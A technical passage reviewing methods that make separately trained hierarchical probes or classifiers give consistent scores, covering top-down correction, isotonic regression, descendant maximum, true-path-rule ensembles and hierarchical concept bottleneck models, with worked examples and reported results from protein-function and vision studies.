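Separately trained linear probes for a branching hierarchy contradict each other on some activations, so making their predictions consistent requires an additional, non-linear step. Most methods for this step come from protein function prediction, where researchers train a separate classifier for each of hundreds or thousands of Gene Ontology terms. In *Consistent probabilistic outputs for protein function prediction* (2008), Obozinski, Lanckriet and colleagues applied classifiers for 2,931 terms to 2,000 mouse proteins. In 10.96% of the parent-child pairs, the classifiers gave the child a higher probability than the parent, and in 4,645 pairs the difference exceeded 0.5. They argue that a biologist who sees such a contradiction will probably trust neither prediction, so consistency is worth having even if it doesn't improve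 accuracy.

### The top-down algorithm

Notaro, Schubach and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction of Human Phenotype Ontology terms by means of hierarchical ensemble methods*, describe a top-down correction for directed acyclic graphs, which they call HTD-DAG. It has three steps:

1. Find the length of the longest path from the root to each concept.
2. Keep the root's score.
3. Go through the other concepts in order of increasing distance, and replace each score with the minimum of itself and the corrected scores of the concept's parents.

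If s_i is the original score of concept i and c_i the corrected one, the third step is

c_i = min(s_i, c_j for every parent j of i)

In the toy hierarchy, suppose the probes give animal 0.9, mammal 0.4, bird 0.3, dog 0.8, whale 0.2, sparrow 0.1 and penguin 0.35. The algorithm lowers dog to 0.4 and penguin to 0.3, and leaves the other scores unchanged.

The result is always consistent. Any path from the root to a parent can be extended by one link to reach its child, so the child's longest distance from the root is at least one more than the parent's. The algorithm therefore reaches every parent before its children. When it sets a child's score, it has already set the scores of all the parents, and the minimum it assigns cannot exceed any of them. No later step changes these scores, so c_child ≤ c_parent on every link.

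Shortest distance from the root would not work, because a child can be close to the root through one parent and far through another. For example, WordNet places "dog" under both "domestic animal" and "canine". In the simplified version below, "domestic animal" and "mammal" are directly under "animal", "carnivore" is under "mammal", and "canine" is under "carnivore".

| Concept | Original score | Shortest distance | Corrected in that order | Longest distance | Corrected in that order |
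|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| domestic animal | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| mammal | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| carnivore | 0.7 | 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.3 |
| canine | 0.7 | 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| dog | 0.6 | 2 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.3 |

With shortest distances, the algorithm reaches "dog" while "canine" still has its original score of 0.7, so it leaves "dog" at 0.6. It then lowers "canine" to 0.3, which creates a violation. The proof requires only that parents come before their children, so any other order that does this would also work.

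Each corrected score is therefore the lowest original score among the concept and all its ancestors. These are the highest consistent scores possible without raising any original score. The algorithm visits each link once, so it is fast even for thousands of concepts.

Taking a minimum only makes sense if the scores of different probes are on the same scale. If a mammal probe gives 0.3 where it should give 0.6, the correction wrongly lowers dog scores above 0.3. Notaro and colleagues rescaled the scores of one of their classifiers, RANKS, before correcting them, because those scores vary in size from term to term.

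### How a parent limits its child's recall

With a good parent probe, top-down correction can greatly improve precision (the share of a probe's positive predictions that are right) while only slightly lowering recall (the share of a concept's examples that the probe finds). In the earlier example, the mammal probe computes x and the dog probe computes x − y − 2. At a cut-off of 0.5, the dog probe finds 92.1% of the dogs and wrongly accepts 7.9% of the sparrows. After correction, a photograph counts as a dog only if the mammal probe accepts it too. The share of sparrows that count as dogs drops to 1.4%, while the share of dogs found drops only to 91.3%.

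Top-down correction reduces a child's recall much more when the parent probe is weak. At any shared cut-off, the child's recall after correction cannot exceed the parent's recall on that child's examples, because every dog that the mammal probe rejects is also rejected as a dog. The parent's overall recall can be high even when its recall on one child's examples is low. If dogs make up 950 of 1,000 mammal photographs, as in the earlier example, and the other 50 show whales, a mammal probe that finds 98% of the dogs but only 10% of the whales has an overall recall of 93.6%. A whale probe that found 90% of the whales on its own will find at most 10% after correction.

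Top-down correction is especially risky for new child concepts. A researcher might add a whale probe under a mammal probe that was trained without whales. If the mammal probe fails on whales, the correction discards most of what the new probe detects. This could easily happen in a deception monitor, because a generic deception probe may miss a type of lie that a specialised probe detects.

Top-down correction also misses more leaves as the hierarchy gets deeper, because the broken chains described earlier all become missed leaves. In a review of the field, *Hierarchical Ensemble Methods for Protein Function Prediction*, Valentini (2014) finds that methods of this general kind raise precision but lower recall.

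### One contradiction, three corrections

Suppose the probes score a photograph 0.4 for "mammal" and 0.8 for "dog". Top-down correction lowers the dog score to 0.4. The maximum method raises the mammal score to 0.8. Isotonic regression looks for the nearest consistent scores and moves both to 0.6. The table gives the total squared error for each possible content of the photograph, with labels of 1 for true and 0 for false:

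| Method | Mammal, dog | Error if it shows a dog | Error if it shows a whale | Error if it shows no mammal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Top-down | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Maximum | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 1.28 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

Top-down correction increases the error if the photograph shows a dog, and taking the maximum increases it if the photograph shows no mammal. Isotonic regression improves on the original scores in all three cases, but another method always does at least as well.

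The best method depends on what photographs with these scores usually show. Top-down correction has a lower average error than isotonic regression if the photographs show non-mammals more often than dogs. The maximum has a lower average error than isotonic regression only if dogs are more than 2.3 times as common as non-mammals, and this ratio must be higher if some of the photographs show other mammals. A researcher with labelled validation data can count how often each case occurs.

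### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression chooses the corrected scores c_i that minimise

Σ (c_i − s_i)², subject to c_child ≤ c_parent on every link

It can never increase the total squared error, provided that the true labels obey the hierarchy rule. To see why, think of a full set of scores as a point s in a space with one dimension per concept. The consistent points form a convex set, because any weighted average of two consistent points is also consistent. Isotonic regression moves s to the nearest point c in this set. The true labels y are also in the set, and so is the line segment from c to y. If the angle at c between the directions to s and to y were less than 90 degrees, a small step from c towards y would lead to a consistent point even closer to s, which is impossible. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, and

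|s − y|² ≥ |s − c|² + |c − y|²

The squared error thus falls by at least |s − c|², the squared length of the correction. In the example, this is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The error falls by exactly that amount if the photograph shows a dog or no mammal, and by 0.48 if it shows a whale.

The guarantee covers the sum over all concepts, so the error for a single concept can still grow. It doesn't cover yes/no predictions either. If the photograph shows no mammal and the cut-off is 0.5, only the dog prediction is wrong before the correction, but both predictions are wrong afterwards.

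In larger hierarchies, isotonic regression pools the scores of connected concepts. If "animal" has a score of 0.5 in the same example, the 0.6 for "mammal" would exceed it, so all three concepts receive their average of 0.57. The corrected scores always lie between the results of top-down correction and those of the maximum. If some were above the highest original score among the concept and its descendants, lowering them all to that limit would bring them closer to the original scores without making any child score higher than its parent. The same argument in reverse gives the lower limit.

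Obozinski and colleagues compared isotonic regression with ten other corrections on their mouse data. They measured precision at four levels of recall in three ways: averaged over terms, averaged over proteins, and computed over all protein-term pairs together. Only isotonic regression was consistently among the best in all three. By their count of significant wins minus losses, it did better than the uncorrected predictions in all but 4 of 360 cases. A related method that uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence as its distance had higher precision among the most confident protein-term pairs.

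Many of the other corrections gave lower precision than the uncorrected predictions. Obozinski and colleagues explain that a correction has to combine many estimates of confidence, and that estimating the right degree of confidence in a prediction is much harder than deciding whether the prediction is roughly right.

One of their examples shows when isotonic regression is better than top-down correction. For the enzyme casein kinase 1, the classifiers confidently and correctly predicted four functions but missed two broader ones, "catalytic activity" and "transferase activity". Isotonic regression corrected both, whereas a top-down pass would have lowered the four correct predictions. But the study did not include top-down correction by the minimum, so it doesn't show which of the two methods is better on average.

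The exact algorithm that Obozinski and colleagues cite is slow for large ontologies because its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of terms. They used an iterative approximation instead.

### The maximum over descendants

The maximum method gives each concept the highest score among itself and its descendants. A parent's descendants include its child and all of the child's descendants, so the parent's new score cannot be lower than the child's. These are the lowest consistent scores possible without lowering any original score.

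The maximum has a weakness as a correction for classifiers that are already trained, because a broad concept may have hundreds of descendants, and a false positive for any one of them raises the scores of all its ancestors. In Obozinski and colleagues' evaluation by term, the maximum was among the five worst corrections.

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks*, avoid part of this problem by including the maximum in training. Their network first computes an ordinary score h for each concept, and a final layer then takes the maximum over descendants. Training this network with the usual cross-entropy loss can push scores in the wrong direction. Suppose a photograph shows a whale, and the scores before the final layer are 0.1 for "mammal" and 0.3 for "dog". The final mammal score is then 0.3, taken from "dog", and the loss is

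−ln(1 − h_dog) − ln(h_dog)

The first term penalises the false dog prediction, and the second rewards the true mammal prediction. The derivative with respect to h_dog is 1/0.7 − 1/0.3 = −1.9, so training raises the dog score even though the photograph shows a whale. The mammal score of 0.1 doesn't appear in the loss, so training doesn't change it.

The problem grows with depth, because each ancestor that is present but takes its score from the wrong child adds another reward for raising the false score. With ten such ancestors, training raises that score whenever it is below 10/11, or about 0.91.

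Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz therefore changed the loss. If a parent is present, its loss uses the maximum score among the parent and those of its descendants that are present. If the parent is absent, the loss uses the maximum among the parent and all its descendants. For the whale, this gives −ln(1 − h_dog) − ln(h_mammal). The derivative is now 1.4 for the dog score and −10 for the mammal score, so training lowers the dog score and raises the mammal score.

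This kind of training lets a parent's score rely on a child's score where that helps. In one example, the child concept was a small rectangle in a plane, and the parent concept covered both that rectangle and a larger one. A small network with top-down correction did well when the small rectangle was inside the large one but poorly when the two were apart. The network trained with the maximum did well at all nine positions tested. When the rectangles were completely apart, this network took the parent's score from the child for every point in the child's rectangle.

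If h comes from linear probes, a mammal detector of this kind could recognise both dogs and whales even when their activations lie on opposite sides of those for sparrows. As before, its success would not show that "mammal" is linearly decodable.

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz tested their method on 20 datasets with 46 to 4,166 classes each. Sixteen came from functional genomics, and the others contained medical images, microalgae and e-mails. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't depend on a cut-off. Their method had the highest value on 17 datasets. The strongest competitor, a neural network called HMCN-F, was usually close behind. On the eight datasets that used the FunCat hierarchy of gene functions, the differences were between 0.001 and 0.008, but on the microalgae their method scored 0.758 and HMCN-F scored 0.530. They took the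 HMCN-F figures from its original paper because its code was not available.

A second experiment compares the maximum with top-down correction. On the validation data of the eight FunCat datasets, a network with top-down correction had an average area of 0.225. Training with the maximum layer and the ordinary loss gave 0.237, and the new loss raised this to 0.241. Most of the gain therefore came from the maximum layer. But only the two networks with the maximum layer were trained with their correction in place, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the maximum would correct classifiers that are already trained. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2021) argue in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* that it makes no sense to change this layer without also changing how the network learns.

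### True path rule ensembles

A fourth method first passes evidence up the hierarchy and then applies top-down correction. It takes its name from the true path rule, the usual term for the hierarchy rule in work on the Gene Ontology. Starting at the bottom, it replaces each concept's score with an average:

b_i = (s_i + sum of b_j over the positive children j) / (1 + number of positive children)

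Only positive children affect their parent's score, because the absence of a child is weak evidence against its parent. Notaro and colleagues adapted the method to graphs in which a concept can have several parents. In their simplest version, a child is positive if its score exceeds its parent's. If "mammal" scores 0.4 and "dog" scores 0.8, the upward pass raises "mammal" to 0.6, and the downward pass lowers "dog" to 0.6.

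The result matches that of isotonic regression in this case, but not in general. If "animal" scores 0.5, the upward pass changes "mammal" to 0.6 and "animal" to 0.55, and the downward pass then sets all three scores to 0.55, whereas isotonic regression would set them to 0.57. The "dog" score counts for half of the new "mammal" score but only a quarter of the new "animal" score, and its weight keeps shrinking for more distant ancestors. Another version therefore gives all positive descendants equal weight.

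Some versions instead count a child as positive if its score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. A child with a score of 0.6 then lowers its parent's score from 0.9 to 0.75, although the two scores were already consistent. The upward pass of the version without a threshold never lowers a score, so its final scores are never below those of plain top-down correction. Its recall at a given cut-off is therefore at least as high, though its precision may be lower.

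The version that usually did best in the experiments has a weight w between 0 and 1:

b_i = w × s_i + (1 − w) × average of b_j over the positive children

With w = 1 the method reduces to top-down correction, and with w = 0 the positive children alone determine the parent's score.

Notaro and colleagues tested these methods on the Human Phenotype Ontology, a hierarchy of abnormalities found in human diseases. The task was to predict which abnormalities are associated with a gene, given its known and predicted links to other genes. They trained separate classifiers for each abnormality, using either a linear SVM or RANKS, which scores a gene by its neighbours in the network. The measure, F_max, combines precision and recall at the cut-off that gives the best result. These are the cross-validated results for 2,134 abnormalities of organs:

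| Correction | F_max with RANKS | F_max with SVM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Top-down | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Weighted true path rule | 0.40 | 0.44 |

PHENOstruct, a more complex method that learns all the terms together, also reached 0.42. Corrections helped RANKS far more than the SVM, so the benefit depends strongly on the original classifiers. On a smaller branch of the ontology with 13 terms, neither correction changed the SVM's F_max of 0.69.

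A harder test used annotations from January 2014 to predict those of 608 genes that received their first annotations by April 2016:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F_max |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM without correction | 0.346 | 0.416 | 0.377 |
| SVM, top-down | 0.358 | 0.403 | 0.379 |
| SVM, weighted true path rule | 0.351 | 0.420 | 0.383 |
| PHENOstruct | 0.304 | 0.452 | 0.364 |

Top-down correction raised precision by about one percentage point and lowered recall by about one, as expected. The weighted true path rule improved both slightly. Its gain in F_max over the uncorrected SVM was statistically significant, but its gain in the area under the precision-recall curve was not. Top-down correction took about 12 minutes including training, the weighted method about 3 hours because of the search for w, and PHENOstruct about 18 hours.

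Recall figures in such tables need to be compared with care, because each method has its own best cut-off. In the cross-validated test, top-down correction appeared to raise the recall of RANKS from 0.43 to 0.49. This is impossible at a fixed cut-off, because the correction never raises a score. Notaro and colleagues also warn that F_max is too optimistic, because its cut-off is chosen using the test results.

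### Conditional probes

All the corrections so far can start from flat probes. Conditional probes require different training, because each one estimates the probability of a child given that its parent is present. The dog probe, for instance, trains only on mammals. The probability of "dog" is then the product along the path:

P(dog) = P(animal) × P(mammal given animal) × P(dog given mammal)

Multiplying estimates of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9 gives 0.77. No factor exceeds 1, so a child's score can never be higher than its parent's.

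The factors have to be conditional probabilities, because a flat probability for "dog" already includes the possibility that the animal is not a mammal, and multiplying it by the mammal probability counts that possibility twice. If flat probes give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for "animal", "mammal" and "dog", the scores are already consistent, but multiplying them lowers the "dog" score from 0.7 to 0.50. Obozinski and colleagues tested this multiplication as a heuristic and found that it did well at ranking proteins for each term but poorly at ranking terms for each protein. A likely reason for the poor result is that deeper terms have more factors, which lowers their scores relative to shallower terms for the same protein.

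A conditional dog probe has an easier task because it doesn't have to tell dogs from birds, but its training also gives it no reason to reject birds. In the toy hierarchy, dogs and whales differ mainly on the habitat axis, so a probe trained on these two gives sparrows nearly the same score as dogs. The mammal probe therefore has to exclude sparrows on its own. Valentini describes a decoder that tends to reject a parent if all its children's conditional scores are close to 0.5. This assumes that a probe trained only on mammals will score everything else near 0.5, but the sparrows show that this assumption can fail.

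Conditional probes also have fewer training examples at deeper levels, and they don't remove the recall limit, since the product for "dog" cannot exceed the probability of "mammal". They are also harder to use when a concept has several parents. Obozinski and colleagues trained one set of conditional classifiers only on examples that belonged to all of a term's parents. Using such a classifier for "dog" requires the probability that the animal is both a canine and a domestic animal, which can't be calculated from the two separate probabilities alone.

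### What to do about a weak parent

A parent probe may be weak because the parent is not linearly decodable or because its training data were poor. A researcher who cannot improve the probe can skip it and connect the concepts below it directly to those above it. If the mammal probe is skipped, for example, the dog score only has to stay below the animal score. The remaining predictions are still consistent with each other, because "is a kind of" is transitive. The mammal probe no longer limits recall for dogs, but it also no longer corrects the dog probe's false positives. If the dog probe wrongly classifies a sparrow as a dog, the error remains, because the animal probe correctly classifies the sparrow as an animal.

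If the application needs a mammal prediction, the researcher can derive it from the child probes, either by taking the maximum of their outputs or by using the weighted true path rule with w = 0. This works only if the child probes cover the whole parent concept. If the only child probes are for dogs and whales, a bat is unlikely to be classified as a mammal. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2020) point out that the design of an earlier neural network relied on the assumption that child concepts fully cover every parent.

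Deriving the parent's score as the maximum of its children's scores also makes it harder to choose cut-offs. The maximum may need a higher cut-off than the child probes to limit false positives, but to guarantee consistent predictions, a parent's cut-off must not exceed any of its children's. *GHIML* (Xu, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2026), which classifies photographs of the seabed, follows this rule when choosing a separate cut-off for each concept. With this restriction, reducing the parent's false positives may require raising the children's cut-offs, which lowers recall.

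A third option is to keep the parent's score but give it less weight. Isotonic regression makes this easy, because each squared difference can have its own weight:

Σ r_i (c_i − s_i)², subject to c_child ≤ c_parent on every link

Here r_i measures the reliability of probe i. If the dog probe has three times the weight of the mammal probe, a mammal score of 0.4 and a dog score of 0.8 both become (0.4 + 3 × 0.8)/4 = 0.7. The result approaches that of taking the maximum as the dog probe's weight increases, and that of top-down correction as the mammal probe's weight increases. The guarantee still holds, but for the weighted squared error.

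The reliabilities are hard to estimate. The mammal probe in the earlier example has an overall recall of 93.6% but finds only 10% of the whales, so a single weight based on its overall accuracy would overstate its reliability for whales. Child concepts often have few examples, which makes their weights uncertain too. Notaro and colleagues suggest weighting classifiers by their estimated accuracy but report no results for this. They did tune w, but it balances parents against children in general and doesn't identify a particular unreliable parent.

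A simpler option is to lower the parent's cut-off. Valentini describes a top-down method with a cut-off that researchers can adjust to trade precision against recall, and they can do this for a single parent. If the cut-offs are 0.3 for "mammal" and 0.5 for "dog", the original scores of 0.4 for "mammal" and 0.8 for "dog" both count as "yes". The researcher has to apply the cut-offs to the original scores first, then reject any child whose parent is rejected. Correcting the scores first would lower "dog" to 0.4, which is below its cut-off. With a lower cut-off for "mammal", the researcher finds more dogs and whales but also accepts more birds as mammals.

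None of the experiments above compares these options for a single weak parent. If only the leaves matter, skipping the parent is probably the best choice, as long as the leaf probes are precise enough without it. If the parent matters too and there are enough labelled examples of every child, weighted isotonic regression is more attractive because it still uses the information from the parent probe.

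### From protein functions to activations

No published study appears to compare these corrections on linear probes of a network's activations. The experiments above tested ordinary classifiers, mostly on data about genes and proteins. Xu and colleagues come closest, since they trained classifiers on embeddings from DINOv3, a vision model, and from a text embedding model. On their multi-label datasets, all versions of their classifier used the maximum layer and the modified loss of Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, so the results cannot show whether another correction would have done better. Their classifiers also combine the embeddings through trained attention layers, which a linear probe doesn't have.

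The proofs also hold for probes, because they concern only scores and a hierarchy, but the size of the gains may differ. Notaro and colleagues note that a correction can do little when the original scores are very poor or already close to optimal, and many probes are far more accurate than classifiers for gene abnormalities. If the probes for a parent and its child tend to fail on the same inputs, top-down correction loses less recall than it would if their errors were independent, but a high child score is also less likely to be available to correct a parent's false negative.

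A direct test would take little compute, since top-down correction, isotonic regression and the true path rule need only the probes' saved scores. Recall should be reported separately for each child concept, because a correction can remove a whale probe's correct predictions while barely changing the average over all concepts.

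## Models and decoders with the hierarchy built in

Top-down correction and isotonic regression repair contradictory scores after the probes produce them. Researchers can also build the hierarchy into the model that predicts the concepts, or into the method that extracts them from a network's activations. Some of these designs make contradictions impossible, while others only make them rarer.

### Concept bottleneck models

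A concept bottleneck model is a network that first predicts named concepts and then computes its answer from them alone. One part turns a photograph into concept scores, such as 0.9 for "fur" and 0.1 for "wings". A second part, often a linear classifier, turns these scores into a class such as "dog". A user can see which concepts led to an answer, correct a wrong concept score and have the model recompute the answer.

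Early versions needed training labels for every concept. Later ones avoid this by using CLIP or a similar model, whose text encoder turns a concept's name into a vector. The concept's score is the cosine similarity between this vector and the image's vector. This design scores each concept separately, so "dog" can be active without "animal", as with flat probes. If a user switches "animal" off, "dog" stays on.

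### Cones in curved space

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot show which of two concepts is a kind of the other. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* therefore replaces similarity with containment. Each concept has a cone and is active if the image's vector lies inside it. If the dog cone lies inside the animal cone, every image that activates "dog" also activates "animal".

The cones lie in hyperbolic space, a curved space whose volume grows exponentially with distance from the origin. The number of concepts in a tree also grows exponentially with depth, so this space has room for all the branches. Each point has an ordinary vector x and one extra coordinate, x₀ = √(1/κ + |x|²), where κ = 0.1 sets the curvature. The half-width of the cone for concept p is

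ω = arcsin(2K / (√κ |p|)), with K = 0.04

Broad concepts lie near the origin and have wide cones. A concept vector of length 0.27 has a half-width of 70°, and one of length 0.5 has a half-width of 30°. To locate an image z relative to the cone, the method extends the line from the origin through p and measures the angle φ between this extension and the line from p to z:

cos φ = (z₀ + κ p₀ ⟨z, p⟩) / (|p| √(κ²⟨z, p⟩² − 1)), with ⟨z, p⟩ = z·p − z₀p₀

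The concept's activation is then

a = max(0, η − φ/ω)

The number η sets how strict the test is. With η = 1.5, an image 35° from the axis of the 70° cone gives an activation of 1, and an image 60° from the axis of the 30° cone gives 0.

The vectors come from HyCoCLIP, a frozen model related to CLIP whose training pushed specific concepts into the cones of general ones. The table gives consistency, the share of active child concepts whose parent is also active, on ImageNet and on SUN397, a dataset of scene photographs. The baselines use cosine similarity and activate the same number of concepts on average.

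| η | SUN397, cosine on CLIP | SUN397, cosine on HyCoCLIP | SUN397, cones on HyCoCLIP | ImageNet, cosine on CLIP | ImageNet, cones on HyCoCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 1.4 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 1.3 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| 1.2 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

On the same HyCoCLIP vectors, cones give roughly double the consistency of cosine similarity, or more. The paper concludes that the new activation rule is the main cause of the improvement. But this comparison overstates the cones' advantage, because cosine similarity does worse on HyCoCLIP than on ordinary CLIP, probably because HyCoCLIP's training does not suit cosine similarity. The gain over cosine similarity on ordinary CLIP, from 0.63 to 0.84 at the loosest setting, is a fairer estimate of what the whole system adds.

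Curvature may matter less than the cones. A version of CLIP trained hierarchically in flat space, on 20 times as much data, reached 0.80 on SUN397 and 0.82 on ImageNet at the loosest setting but fell behind at the strictest. The concept vectors are also so short that the space around them is almost flat. For a concept at (0.5, 0) and an image at (0, 1), φ is 118° with this curvature and 117° without it.

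The paper describes its activations as "hierarchically consistent by construction", but at the strictest setting most active children on both datasets lack an active parent. Consistency by construction would require the child cones to lie inside the parent cones, and the paper's own calibration suggests that they usually don't. For 4,504 parent-child pairs from WordNet, it measured how much wider the parent's cone would have to be to contain the child's vector. The fitted factor is 8.62 × (|p| − 0.09), where |p| is the length of the parent's vector. This gives 1.6 for a length of 0.27 and 3.5 for a length of 0.5, so the typical child lies well outside its parent's cone.

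The cones also improve classification, mainly when the final classifier can use only a few concepts. With a limit of ten active concepts, accuracy on ImageNet was 34.6%, compared with about 15% for cosine similarity on either CLIP or HyCoCLIP vectors. On SUN397 it was 58.3%, against 53.4% for cosine similarity on CLIP and 44.2% on HyCoCLIP. Without the limit, the advantage over cosine similarity on HyCoCLIP shrank to 0.2 points on both datasets. An ordinary linear probe on the same vectors reached 65.4% on ImageNet, about seven points more than the best bottleneck, so the named concepts leave out some information that a linear classifier can use.

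The cones also let a user correct several concepts at once. In one example, the model mistook a locker room for a server room. When the user switched off "electrical equipment", the method also switched off "circuit breaker" and "technical equipment", and the answer changed to "locker room". The method finds these descendants using the widened cones from the calibration, so it can miss a true descendant or switch off an unrelated concept.

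### Two levels and a consistency loss

Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, put the hierarchy into the training objective instead. Their model, HIL-CBM, has one set of concepts and one classifier for broad classes such as "dog", and another set and classifier for narrow classes such as "Tibetan mastiff". One additional loss encourages both sets of concepts to depend on the same regions of the photograph. Another is meant to make the two classifiers agree. It applies a single softmax to the outputs of both classifiers together, and up to a constant it equals

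loss = −log q(narrow label) − log q(broad label)

where q is the share of the softmax that goes to the correct label at each level.

This loss contains only the probabilities of the correct labels, so it reduces contradictions only by reducing errors, although Xie and colleagues describe it as a direct penalty on inconsistent predictions. Suppose a photograph shows a golden retriever, and the softmax gives 0.2 to "golden retriever" and 0.3 to "dog". The loss is 2.81 whether the other 0.5 goes to "Labrador", so that the model consistently predicts a Labrador and a dog, or to "Siamese cat", so that it predicts a Siamese cat and a dog.

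This may be why the improvement was modest. With the loss, the two classifiers agreed on 84.4% of ImageNet photographs, up from 80.8%, and on 89.6% of those in CUB-200, a dataset of birds, up from 87.5%. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by about three percentage points for narrow classes and four for broad ones.

A simpler method, looking up the parent of the narrow prediction, would have given more accurate broad labels and no contradictions. On ImageNet, the narrow prediction belonged to the correct broad class for 87.8% of photographs, while the broad classifier was right for 81.5%. On CUB-200, the figures were 84.3% and 83.1%. Malashin and colleagues found the same advantage for detailed labels in their probes of ResNet-18.

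Looking up the broad label would remove its separate explanation, which is the main purpose of HIL-CBM. Fifty people rated explanations for 35 photographs on a scale from 1 to 5. HIL-CBM averaged 3.39 for helping them understand the classification, compared with 2.85 for a single-level model. The hierarchy also helps with corrections. Once a user corrects the broad class, the model can restrict the narrow classifier to the classes under it, so the two labels agree.

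### Corrections that move up the tree

HIL-CBM has two levels of classes, but no links between individual concepts. *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) introduced Deep-HiCEM, which arranges the concepts themselves in a tree of any depth and needs labels only for the top level. In a dataset of computer-generated kitchens, for instance, the researchers labelled whether a picture contained fruit, and their method then searched for sub-concepts such as "apple" and finer ones such as "red apple".

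The method first trains an ordinary concept model and searches its internal vectors for recurring patterns. It looks for finer patterns only where a broader one is active, so each finer pattern has a parent. These patterns supply the labels for training Deep-HiCEM, which computes two vectors for every concept, one for its presence and one for its absence, and derives a child concept's vectors from its parent's. But Deep-HiCEM calculates each concept's probability from that concept's own two vectors, and this calculation does not prevent a child's probability from exceeding its parent's.

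The model applies the hierarchy rule when a user makes a correction. If the user marks "red apple" as present in a picture, the model can also mark "apple" and "fruit" as present. This complements the hyperbolic model, where switching off a parent concept also switches off its descendants. Both updates follow from the same rule, but neither prevents contradictions before the user makes a correction.

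Deep-HiCEM predicted the sub-concepts in the kitchen pictures with an average AUC of 0.80 and the finer ones with 0.79. These figures somewhat overstate its performance, because Hill and colleagues matched each reference concept to the best-fitting discovered concept and excluded poor matches. The model recognised the recipe in 58% of the pictures, about as often as a shallower version, while a network without named concepts reached 63%. Correcting the discovered concepts often raised task accuracy but sometimes lowered it, especially on the kitchen pictures. Hill and colleagues suspect that errors in the discovered labels caused the drops. A correction that moves up the tree can also be wrong if the link it follows is wrong, and here an automatic search produced the links.

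### Searching down the tree

Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, guarantee consistency by restricting what the decoder may return. They average the CLIP vectors of each class's photographs to get a vector for each leaf, and average the vectors of a concept's children to get a vector for the parent. Their dictionary consists of the top-level vectors and the differences between each child and its parent. The decoder then describes a photograph of a dog as

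image ≈ α₁ animal + α₂ (mammal − animal) + α₃ (dog − mammal)

Ordinary matching pursuit, a standard method for finding such sums, repeatedly picks the dictionary entry that best matches what the previous picks have left unexplained. It ignores the tree, so it can return "dog − mammal" without "animal". For example, suppose "animal" is (1, 0, 0), "mammal − animal" is (0, 1, 0), "dog − mammal" is (0, 0, 1), and the image is (0.8, 0.9, 1.2). With two picks, ordinary matching pursuit chooses "dog − mammal" and then "mammal − animal". The hierarchical version must start at the top and then pick only children of its last choice, so it returns "animal" and then "mammal − animal".

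The result is always a path down from the root, so it never violates the hierarchy rule. It can still be wrong, because an early mistake can send the search down the wrong branch. To reduce this risk, the search keeps several candidate paths and picks the one that reconstructs the image best. Returning a single path also assumes that a photograph shows one thing. If it shows a dog and a car, the search returns the path for only one of them.

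On ImageNet, with a 14-level hierarchy, the hierarchical search recovered the correct concepts with better precision and recall than a supervised concept bottleneck model, ordinary pursuit, and a decoder that picks the nearest child at every level. Its advantage was largest when there were few photographs per class, and in that setting it also classified images most accurately among the interpretable methods.

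Each parent is defined as the average of its children, so if it has exactly two, their differences from it point in opposite directions. The published algorithm ranks entries by the absolute value of their match, so the two children always tie. Later levels may break the tie if the search keeps both, but between two leaves, only the sign of the coefficient indicates which one the image shows. Averaging also means that the children's differences from their parent have an average dot product of zero with the parent's vector. The near-perpendicular differences that Nguyen and colleagues report for CLIP therefore partly result from this definition.

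### Extracting the tree from the encoder

HIL-CBM and the search down the tree both need an existing hierarchy, which may come from people or an automatic method. For ImageNet, Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 group the classes. *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the tree from the encoder's vectors. The method starts with the average vector for each class and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until only one remains. Each merge creates a parent, whose vector is the average of its children's vectors. The method then names each parent after the WordNet concept with the closest text vector, and uses no name twice.

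To classify a photograph, the decoder starts at the root and moves to the closer of the two children until it reaches a leaf. Its answers are always consistent with the extracted tree, but the tree may be implausible. In one example with ten classes, the tree extracted from the image vectors of the model SigLIP grouped "bird" and "deer" under the name "avifaunal".

Schwalbe and colleagues tested 13 vision-language models. They compared the tree's accuracy with that of the ordinary method, which picks the closest class directly:

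| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy with the tree | Accuracy without the tree | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 82% | 87% | 94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| CUB-200 | 200 | 22% | 49% | 37% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 18% | 68% | 26% |

They use the ratio to measure how faithfully the tree reflects the encoder's classifications. Much of the decline may come from the number of decisions. A binary tree needs about ten decisions to separate 1,000 classes, and if each decision is independently correct 87% of the time, all ten are correct only 25% of the time. As with top-down correction, a wrong decision near the root rules out every leaf on the correct branch.

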